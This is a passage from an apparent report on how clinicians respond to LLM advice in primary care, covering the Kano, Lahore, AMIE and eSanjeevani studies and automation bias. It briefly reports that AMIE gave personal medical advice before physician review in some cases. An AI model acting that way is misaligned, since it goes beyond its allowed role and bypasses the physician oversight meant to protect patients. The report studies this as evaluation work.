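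The blinding was not perfect. Until 25 February, a software error always put the unassisted note first, and physicians tended to judge the first note more harshly. The researchers therefore used physicians' ratings only for the 491 later patients. Even then, physicians who guessed which note was assisted were right 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

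Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33% in response to the feedback. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans and 63% of the assisted ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer to 2 more, so the feedback did not produce a large drop in the share of plans with errors.

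The other changes were smaller. Plans lacking a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, and plans lacking needed care instructions fell from 41% to 39%. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. For about half of the patients, the physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm, and for the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often.

### Which recommendations the health workers followed

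The model recommended 3.8 changes per patient, and health workers made 34% of them. To see whether they picked the useful ones, the researchers had GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, label whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's or take it further away. The percentages below are the share of recommendations that health workers followed.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it led closer to the physician's plan | Followed if it led further away |
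|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers rejected about two-thirds of the unhelpful recommendations and 63% of the helpful ones. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the human in the loop does not filter out the less helpful advice.

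The breakdown by type of recommendation is a little more encouraging. Health workers followed half of the useful recommendations about drugs but only a third of the unhelpful ones, and with roughly 300 of each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They were also fairly good at rejecting poor advice for patients. The overall gap in how often they followed useful and unhelpful recommendations is small partly because more than a third of the useful ones concerned the history and examination, which health workers seldom acted on. The unhelpful ones were mostly about drugs and tests, where health workers made changes more readily.

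The model's advice was weakest on laboratory tests, where more than half of its recommendations led away from the physician's choice. Health workers followed the good and bad recommendations at almost the same rate.

With p = 0.64, h = 0.35, r = 0.37 and m = 0.34, the formula predicts a final error rate of 53% in Kano, 10 percentage points below the rate the physicians found. The formula counts each plan as either right or wrong, so one rescue makes a wrong plan right. A real plan with a wrong drug, a missing diagnosis and no follow-up instructions still contains errors after the health worker corrects the drug.

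### Errors that went unreported

After each patient, the health workers answered three short questions about the model's feedback. They reported a model error in 0.5% of visits, or about three of 642. Yet in the exit survey, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a health worker who noticed a single error in the whole study could truthfully agree with the survey statement. Each health worker saw about 31 patients. If the ten had noticed just one error each, they would have noticed errors in about 1.6% of visits, still three times as many as were reported. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that reports fell short because anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation.

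Even 1.6% is small compared with the average of 1.3 recommendations per patient that led away from the physician's plan. Many of those recommendations were probably harmless differences of opinion, and some of GPT-5's labels may be wrong. But the health workers also said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and 17 of 19 said they trusted its advice. A manager who relied on staff reports would have concluded that the software was almost faultless.

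### Who decides what was right

The Kano study is unusual because several different standards judged the same plans, and they gave different answers.

| Standard | Problem measured | Unassisted plan | Assisted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading the notes of 59 selected patients | Any error | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Any error | 93% | 90% |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | Any error | 64% | 63% |
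| Laboratory tests for three conditions | Wrong treatment | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the academics' ratings show a difference that chance cannot easily explain. The 59 patients are also not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the on-site physicians expected serious harm from the unassisted plan or saw a large difference between the two plans.

The researchers' manual review found that the academics gave the assisted plans more credit for dealing with high blood pressure. The academics had four years of postgraduate training and may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that someone who had come about a sore joint would keep taking blood pressure tablets. The data fit both explanations. The on-site estimate for these 59 patients is also imprecise, ranging from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 6 more,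 so part of the disagreement could be due to chance.

More generally, readers of notes are likely to see larger gains because the LLM works from the same text they do. They can check whether the drug matches the diagnosis and whether the diagnosis matches the recorded symptoms, and an LLM is good at repairing these mismatches. But if the health worker recorded the wrong symptoms, the repaired note will be consistent and still wrong, and only someone who has examined the patient is likely to notice.

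For malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, the researchers used laboratory tests, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. They offered tests to every patient in the relevant age and sex groups who had suitable symptoms, even if no clinician had asked for one. They could then count how many of the patients with a positive result would have been tested under each plan.

| Condition | Patients with a positive test | Tested under the unassisted plan | Tested under the assisted plan | Tested under the physician's plan |
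|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

After the feedback, health workers added 15 urine tests and 27 anaemia tests to their plans, and each set found one more patient with the condition it tested for. They also dropped malaria tests for 22 patients who did not have malaria.

Good advice can also go wrong in how the clinician responds to it. In one case, the model told the health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The patient happened to have malaria, but another patient treated this way might not.

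On-site physicians would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 6 of the 15 with malaria, so their plans are an imperfect standard. If the model recommended an anaemia test that the physician had not thought of, the researchers counted the recommendation as a departure from the physician's plan, even if the patient was anaemic. Some of the 35% of recommendations that led away from the physicians' plans must therefore have been good. Laboratory tests avoid this problem, but they cover only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare.

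The choice of standard matters for most of the evidence from Kenya. Korom and colleagues measured errors from records alone, as did the *Nature Health* review. In the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues found a clear improvement in the notes but not in treatment failures, a split similar to the disagreement between the academics and the on-site physicians in Kano. Records are good evidence of a wrong dose, a dangerous drug combination or a missing test for a symptom the clinician wrote down, but weak evidence of whether the diagnosis was right. A catch rate based on records therefore mostly measures how often clinicians catch the errors visible in them.

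### How a clinic could measure this itself

A clinic can estimate its own rescue and misleading rates if its record system saves the clinician's plan from before the advice, the advice, and the final plan.

The reviewers then need enough wrong advice to study. If 7.8% of replies contain a harmful suggestion, finding 100 of them takes about

100 / 0.078 ≈ 1,280 records.

The actual yield would probably be between 80 and 120. In 2024, Penda's clinics averaged about 1,600 visits a month each, with advice given in roughly 760 of them, so one clinic would produce enough records in under two months. Alternatively, 16 clinics could contribute 80 each. Reading the records would take the most work, since a physician would need more than 100 hours at an assumed five minutes per record. Researchers who plant known errors in the advice avoid this search.

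With 100 harmful suggestions, the margin of error on the misleading rate is about 10 percentage points either way. It is wider in practice because the same clinicians appear repeatedly and tend to repeat their habits. The *Nature Health* review planned for this repetition to halve its effective sample size, which would widen the margin here to 14 points. That is precise enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 60%, but not to rank individual clinicians, since a network of 100 clinicians would have about one harmful suggestion each. Suggestions that raise a major safety concern make up 2.5% of replies, so finding 100 of them would take about 4,000 records.

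The rescue rate is easier to measure. At the Kenyan rates, the same 1,280 records would include about 420 risky plans on which the model gave helpful advice. That would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, before adjusting for clinicians who appear more than once.

A clinic with less time could review only the visits in which the clinician changed the plan after seeing the advice, about 480 of the 1,280. These would include every visit in which wrong advice led the clinician to drop a correct plan, so the clinic would still learn how often this happens per 1,000 patients. It would not learn how often clinicians catch wrong advice, because the review would leave out the visits in which they rejected it.

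The sample has to be random, because staff reports would miss nearly everything, as they did in Kano, and a sample of red alerts would leave out dangerous plans that the software marked green. Reviewers should judge the first and final plans in random order, without labels, before they see the advice.

Because harmful advice is uncommon, even careful reviewers will raise many false alarms. If they wrongly flag 3 in every 100 sound replies, then in 1,000 records with 78 flags, about 28 of the flags would be mistakes, more than a third. A second physician should therefore check every flagged reply, and a sample of the others to find harmful advice that the first reviewer missed.

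To find errors that never reached the note, the clinic would need a second clinician to examine some of the patients on the same day. At Kano's rate, about 76 patients would yield 100 recommendations that led away from the second clinician's plan. The clinic would still have to work out which of these recommendations would have harmed the patient and which were better than the second clinician's choice.

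## Why wrong advice gets through, and what reduces it

In some experiments, researchers plant errors in the advice so that they know which advice is wrong. Most of these experiments use written cases, and those described here involved physicians, not the nurses and clinical officers who staff many primary care clinics. Still, they provide the best clues to why clinicians accept wrong advice and what might prevent this.

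The usual explanation is automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises this research and explains that people may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a red alert that recommends the wrong drug can cause an error of commission, and a green tick beside a dangerous plan can cause an error of omission.

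The term "automation bias" names the behaviour but doesn't explain it. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early studies, most of them on clinical decision support. They found that the way software presents its advice and the work needed to verify it both affect automation bias.

### Time and the effort of checking

Clinicians who check the software's advice usually find nothing wrong. Suppose a rural nurse sees 70 patients a day and the software gives harmful advice for 7.8% of them, the rate that reviewers found at Penda in 2024. If she spends two minutes checking each reply, she will spend 2 hours 20 minutes a day and find five or six harmful replies at best. That is about 26 minutes for each one, when she has under seven minutes per patient. She would have to skip most of the checks, even if she did not trust the software much.

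The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. AI Consult lets clinicians copy parts of its advice into the record, while a clinician who disagrees has to write something else. That extra effort may lead clinicians to accept the advice even when they have doubts.

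In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, and in another 29 they corrected a mistake. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth under pressure. These are descriptive figures from a small sample. The 560 assessments include those with correct advice, so the 7% is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice.

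### Experience

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings with a right suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
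| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would not have seen that experience mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Primary care is different, because a clinician can ask the patient another question, but a newly qualified clinical officer may well be easier to mislead than a more experienced colleague.

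### Advice that reads well

LLMs write fluently whether or not they are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this fluency worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case, advice with references. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the software's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

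The physicians answered before seeing the software's advice, so the study measures both how often the advice corrected them and how often it misled them. When a physician was wrong and the software was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and the software was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). These physicians could tell good advice from bad much better than the Kano health workers.

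But that ability depended on how the physicians judged the sources. When they thought no source supported the software's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Trusting the sources was generally reasonable, since the software was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others.

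The researchers did not randomly assign which answers would have convincing sources. A physician who already found the software's answer attractive may have read the sources more generously, so part of the gap could come from that initial preference rather than from the sources. With only 48 cases, the size of the gap is also uncertain.

In this study, the software was wrong more often when the physician's first answer was also wrong (20% of cases) than when that answer was right (9%), presumably because some questions were hard for everybody.

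### The belief that someone else is checking

A clinician may check less carefully if a supervisor audits the notes or a pharmacist reviews the prescriptions. The supervisor or pharmacist may in turn rely on the clinician, who saw the patient. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, lists this "diffusion of responsibility" among the likely causes of automation bias, along with fatigue and overconfidence in technology. The trial was not designed to separate these causes.

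In a hypothetical example, a clinician and a pharmacist would each catch 60% of errors working alone. If both stay that careful when they work together and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past them. If each relaxes and catches 35%, about 42% get through, slightly more than the 40% one careful person would miss. A second reviewer helps less than managers expect if each reviewer knows about the other, but nobody seems to have measured how much less in primary care.

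### The Lahore trial

Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases) and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind AI Consult. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes for 22 of the physicians, and planted none for the other 22.

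In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
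| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The journal *NEJM AI* published the final version in 2026. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician. The advice could not mislead physicians who never opened it, so its effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

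However, because both groups had advice, the gap between them includes both automation bias and the help from correct advice that the second group did not receive. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis unaided might get it right with correct advice and miss it with flawed advice, without abandoning a correct judgement.

The raw figures for the top diagnosis show how much this matters. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes without planted errors, the second group must have been right on about 62% of the flawed ones. Then, if wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer,

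share right without advice × (1 − misleading rate) = 62%.

The trial had no group without advice, so the first number is unknown.

| Assumed share right without advice | Misleading rate that would give 62% |
|---|---|
| 62% | 0% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 31% |

The trial gives strong evidence that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among physicians with training. It gives much weaker evidence of how often wrong advice makes physicians drop a correct diagnosis.

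### What vignettes leave out

The Lahore experiment was easier than practice in two respects. The physicians were given the history, the examination and the first laboratory results in a vignette. In a clinic, someone has to collect these, and advice can go wrong if they miss something. The physicians also had 12.5 minutes per case, while Penda's clinical officers had a median of 11 minutes for a whole visit.

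In other ways it was harder. The physicians could not examine the patient again, ask a colleague or see whether the patient improved. Nobody would suffer if they were wrong, which may have made them less careful. Half of the advice in the second group contained an error, far more than at Penda. A physician who noticed one planted error may have become suspicious of the rest, whereas someone who has seen 50 good replies has little reason to suspect the next one.

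Researchers have started to test more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the simulated patient. It also found signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of those who did not, and could not tell them apart. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians ignored the chatbot, or if it mostly wrote what they would have written anyway.

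### Nine physicians who mostly improved

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, found much better results. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per patient. They then read a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved for 51 plans and fell for 6. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4% of cases and dropped a required test in 3.5%.

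The physicians did not accept all of the model's advice. In one case, the model recommended starting levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician rejected that advice but followed other suggestions.

More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, where the physicians had most to learn. The results look less reassuring for the 95 cases that belonged in a primary care clinic. In those, 16 plans improved and 5 got worse, so five of the six downgrades were in the physicians' own field. Adherence still rose, from 61% to 74%, but about three plans improved for each one that got worse, compared with more than eight overall.

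Three differences help to explain why this study and the Lahore trial seem to disagree.

| Study | Participants | When they saw the advice | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial | 44 physicians with AI training | Whenever they chose to open it | Errors in half of the vignettes for one group |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | After giving an answer | 92 of 736 cases (12.5%) |
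| Bergamaschi and colleagues | 9 primary care physicians | After writing a plan | Major errors in under 1% of replies to a larger set of similar cases |

How often the advice is wrong probably matters most. Applying the formula for the final error rate to the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured (29% of first answers wrong, 64% rescue, 35% misleading) shows that advice does more good than harm until about 43% of it is wrong. This assumes that people treat the advice the same way however often it fails. The same clinicians would do slightly worse with advice than without it if 50% of it were wrong, as in Lahore, and much better if only 8% were wrong.

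If under 1% of replies contained a dangerous error, the nine physicians would have seen perhaps one or two in 200 cases, so the study provides almost no evidence of how often they would catch one. Harmful edits were rare at least partly because few replies contained harmful advice.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Gemini models wrote the cases, gave the advice and graded the plans, though the grading model mostly agreed with physicians' ratings of the AI's own plans. The grading penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours the exhaustive lists that LLMs produce. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

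### Training

Twenty hours of training did not protect the Lahore physicians from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial, with 60 physicians, all of whom had also been trained. To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to randomise which physicians receive it.

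General warnings probably aren't enough, because a clinician who knows that LLMs make mistakes still has to work out which replies are wrong. Training on the errors a particular tool makes at a particular clinic could be more useful. At Penda, for example, clinicians could learn that the model might misread local shorthand or apply sea-level oxygen ranges in Nairobi.

### Committing to a plan first

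Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The idea is that people who already have a plan will notice a disagreement and think about it, when they might otherwise simply adopt the suggestion.

Having clinicians answer before they see the advice is far from a complete remedy. The dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the software was wrong. The Kano health workers also wrote a plan first, yet followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results might have been worse in that order. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians made better diagnoses than colleagues with conventional resources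 whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Committing first can also make clinicians so attached to their own plans that they ignore good advice as well as bad. That is a serious drawback where advice is usually right and health workers often need it. In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. The physicians' diagnostic reasoning did not improve significantly, although the model did well by itself.

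### Showing reasons

Explanations can make people more or less reliant on software. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out. For instance, a reply might say that naproxen can raise blood pressure and that this patient's reading is 163/107. The health worker can check that in seconds. If the reply says that the clinical picture fits bacterial pneumonia, the health worker has to listen to the chest again, so the explanation has saved no work.

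The form of the explanation also affects whether clinicians follow wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a list looks thorough but gives the reader little to check.

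*AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Together with the results on references, this suggests that clinics should not treat an explanation as a safety feature until someone has tested it on wrong advice, because an explanation that raises trust in all advice, right or wrong, will look excellent in a trial where the software is nearly always right.

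### A traffic light from three models

The Lahore team then tested a remedy. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in the advice for three. This time both groups were offered the flawed advice, but one group also saw two cues. Its diagnostic score was 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

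The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which appeared above the advice as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was a coloured light for each case, based on the average of three LLMs' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, under the same title, gives the rules.

| Average confidence of the three models | Light |
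|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Red |
| At or above it, but under 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice, so only two of the three were other models.

Averaging the models' confidence can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. If two models are certain and the third is 55% confident, the average is 85% and the light is orange, as it would be if all three were 99% confident. A clinician who could see that one model strongly disagreed might look more closely than the colour suggests.

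An error shared by all three models is worse, because if they all give the same wrong answer with full confidence, the light turns green beside wrong advice. The physicians still saw a standard warning with a green light, but a warning that appears every time is easy to ignore. Models trained on similar text may well make the same errors, especially about diseases and treatments that the text rarely covers.

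In an invented example, the software gives wrong advice for 80 of 1,000 patients. A second model flags 10% of the sound advice and, where it doesn't make the same mistake, 80% of the wrong advice.

| | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with a flag | 64 | 32 |
| Wrong advice without a flag | 16 | 48 |
| Sound advice with a flag | 92 | 92 |
| Share of unflagged advice that is wrong | 1.9% | 5.5% |

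Even with shared errors, unflagged advice is wrong less often than the original 8%. But a clinician who stops checking unflagged advice would let through three times as many errors as the first column shows.

The Lahore result probably overstates how well the light works. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so none came from the models doing the rating, and GPT-5.1 may have detected that the altered advice differed from what it would have recommended. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a harder and more relevant test.

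The high share of wrong advice in the trial could also hide a drawback of the cues. Suppose they raise the score by 20 points on flawed cases but lower it by 5 points on sound ones, because some red lights are false alarms. In a trial where half of the advice is flawed, the average gain is 7.5 points, close to the real result. In a clinic where 8% is flawed, they would lower the average by 3 points. The preprint's headline result combines both kinds of case, so it cannot rule this out.

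The scoring gave diagnosis a lot of weight. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, while each correct supporting finding earned one. A modest number of changed diagnoses could therefore account for the whole gain. The weighting is reasonable because the researchers most wanted to protect diagnosis, but the trial does not show whether physicians would have treated patients better. The trial also tested both cues together, so a clinic that can use only the accuracy reminder has no evidence that it works alone.

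### Fewer alerts

Fewer false alarms should reduce alert fatigue and help clinicians take the remaining warnings seriously. At Penda in 2025, red alerts became less frequent and clinicians resolved more of them, but the coaching and the faster software may explain that.

Fewer alerts might not help clinicians spot wrong advice. Clinicians would have more time to consider each alert, but they might also trust each one more. Those who treat the absence of an alert as approval will also miss more problems when alerts are less frequent. A clinic that cuts its alerts should therefore check a sample of visits that had no alerts, as well as how clinicians respond to the remaining ones.

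### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software for years might become worse at diagnosis, and so less able to notice its mistakes. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat an LLM as an answer engine may lose the habit of forming their own hypotheses, though this concern comes largely from opinion papers and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office-type work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

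The opposite could also happen if clinicians learn from the alerts, as Korom and colleagues suspected they did at Penda. Experiments that last 75 minutes cannot show which happens, but a clinic could find out by turning the software off for a few weeks each year for randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their work with their records from before the clinic adopted it.

### What a primary care trial would need

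None of the experiments on remedies took place during real primary care visits, and none included clinical officers, nurses or community health extension workers. These health workers may be easier to mislead than physicians, as the mammogram results suggest, but they may also gain more from correct advice. A remedy that makes them doubt all of the software's advice could do more harm in a rural health post than in a hospital with a specialist on site.

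Planting dangerous errors in advice about real patients would be unethical, so a field trial would have to rely on errors the software makes by itself. For example, it could give a confidence signal to some clinicians, chosen at random, and compare how often each group acts on harmful advice. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a fall from 40% to 25% would require about 150 harmful replies in each group. At Penda's 2024 rate of harmful replies, that means about 1,900 visits per group, or 3,800 if repeated visits by the same clinicians halve the effective sample. Penda's clinics would have enough patients, with more than 78,000 visits in three months, but physicians would have to read about 7,600 records. At five minutes each, that would take more than 600 hours.

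## Arrangements in which the clinician sets limits or signs off later

Penda's clinical officers and the Kano health workers could check the software's advice against the patient in front of them. In some newer arrangements, the person with the final say never meets the patient. A doctor may approve a plan by telemedicine, sign off later on a draft written by an AI, or set limits in advance and let software make each decision within them. These arrangements let one doctor cover more patients, but with less time for each case and fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

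### Sign-off by a distant doctor

eSanjeevani, India's national telemedicine service, connects health workers at local primary care centres with doctors at larger hospitals. These calls make up over 93% of its use, according to IMPRI's *eSanjeevani*, a policy institute's profile of the service. In the rest, patients contact a doctor directly.

The service has had built-in decision support since March 2023. The patient's symptoms go into a structured form whose questions depend on age, sex and earlier answers. The software then suggests possible diagnoses to the doctor and recommends a hospital department. The preprint *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani* describes how a government AI centre developed the software. The developers had records of 64 million consultations, but extracted only 220,000 that matched a standard medical vocabulary. These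 contained 29,000 differently worded symptoms, which the team cut to 115 and later expanded to 300.

The form may help more than the suggested diagnoses. MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for eSanjeevani*, a project page for the tool, lists problems its developers found in earlier consultations, including inaccurate records of symptoms, referrals to the wrong department and heavy caseloads. A form at least gives the doctor the same basic information about each patient.

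Because the consultation is live, the doctor can ask the health worker to count the child's breaths again before anyone gives a drug. But the doctor cannot listen to the chest and relies on the same form as the software. If the health worker leaves out a symptom, the doctor will miss it too unless they think to ask. The service can also connect to diagnostic devices, which give the doctor some information that does not depend on the health worker's judgement.

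The published evidence mostly measures how much the software is used. Wadhwani AI's *Smarter Telemedicine Consultations*, a page by the tool's developer, reports 234 million teleconsultations and coverage of 31 diagnoses. Primary care patients have many more conditions than that. If a patient's illness is not among the 31, every suggestion will be wrong, and the doctor has to recognise this. The preprint's abstract claims better diagnosis but gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often the software's suggestions led doctors to correct a mistake or how often doctors rejected a wrong suggestion.

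### Approval after the conversation

Google has tested a version of AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, that questions the patient by text but leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a physician (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). A second AI component tries to remove any personal medical advice from each message before the patient sees it. When the conversation ends, the system writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

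The physician sees the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Since the patient is supposed to receive no diagnosis before this point, the physician can still stop a wrong plan. But the patient has left the conversation, so getting even one missing answer requires contacting them again.

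In the study, actors playing patients went through each of 60 invented cases with AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). All three had to withhold advice, and experienced physicians reviewed their notes without knowing who had written them.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
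|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal advice before the review | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Good overall quality after the review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

AMIE did best on diagnosis and overall quality. However, the clinicians do not normally work by text while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates their performance. The study also used actors with a script, and real patients are less orderly.

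Independent physicians judged that the reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. AMIE was usually right, so the reviewers had more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Software advice carries the same risk for strong clinicians, who are usually right without it. The independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the AMIE cases, mostly because they thought the edits were inadequate.

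Two results concern errors that sign-off may not prevent. In 6 of the 60 cases, AMIE gave personal medical advice before a physician had seen anything. Its questions also covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that the examiners considered important, although the two groups of clinicians covered fewer. A reviewer can notice from the transcript that a question was not asked, but only by reading closely and thinking about what is missing.

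### How much time the reviewer has

Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a physician can cover about 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as many patients. This is a useful gain, but it is much smaller than the 13-fold difference in physicians per person between the OECD and sub-Saharan Africa.

The table describes a hypothetical eight-hour day without breaks, in which a consultation takes 11 minutes, as at Penda, and a review takes 60% as long. The last two rows use the rural nurse's load of 70 patients a day.

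| Physician's work | Cases per day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Full consultations | 44 | 11 minutes |
| Reviews at AMIE's pace | 73 | 6.6 minutes |
| Reviews for two rural nurses | 140 | 3.4 minutes |
| Reviews for five rural nurses | 350 | 82 seconds |

Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read about 340 words in 82 seconds. That is enough for a short note but not a transcript, and reading for the full 82 seconds leaves no time to think or call the nurse.

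The physician could instead review 73 of the 350 cases properly and approve the other 277 unread. If a proper review catches 60% of errors, reviewing a random 73 would catch about 12.5% of all errors. A quick look at every case would do better if it caught more than that. Choosing which cases to review improves on a random sample only if the software or the nurse can identify the risky ones. If the 73 chosen cases contained half of the errors, the physician would catch 30% of all errors.

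Cost is another limit. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, paid experts US$9.17 to assess each answer to a question from a Rwandan community health worker. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of the country's about 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. The cheaper check would still cost about 260 times as much as the LLM's answer. The experts scored each answer on 11 measures, so a simple approval would be quicker but less thorough.

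### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025, is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Their dose often has to rise in steps until their blood glucose is under control, and arranging each step through a clinic takes time. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text, and the app gives the next instruction.

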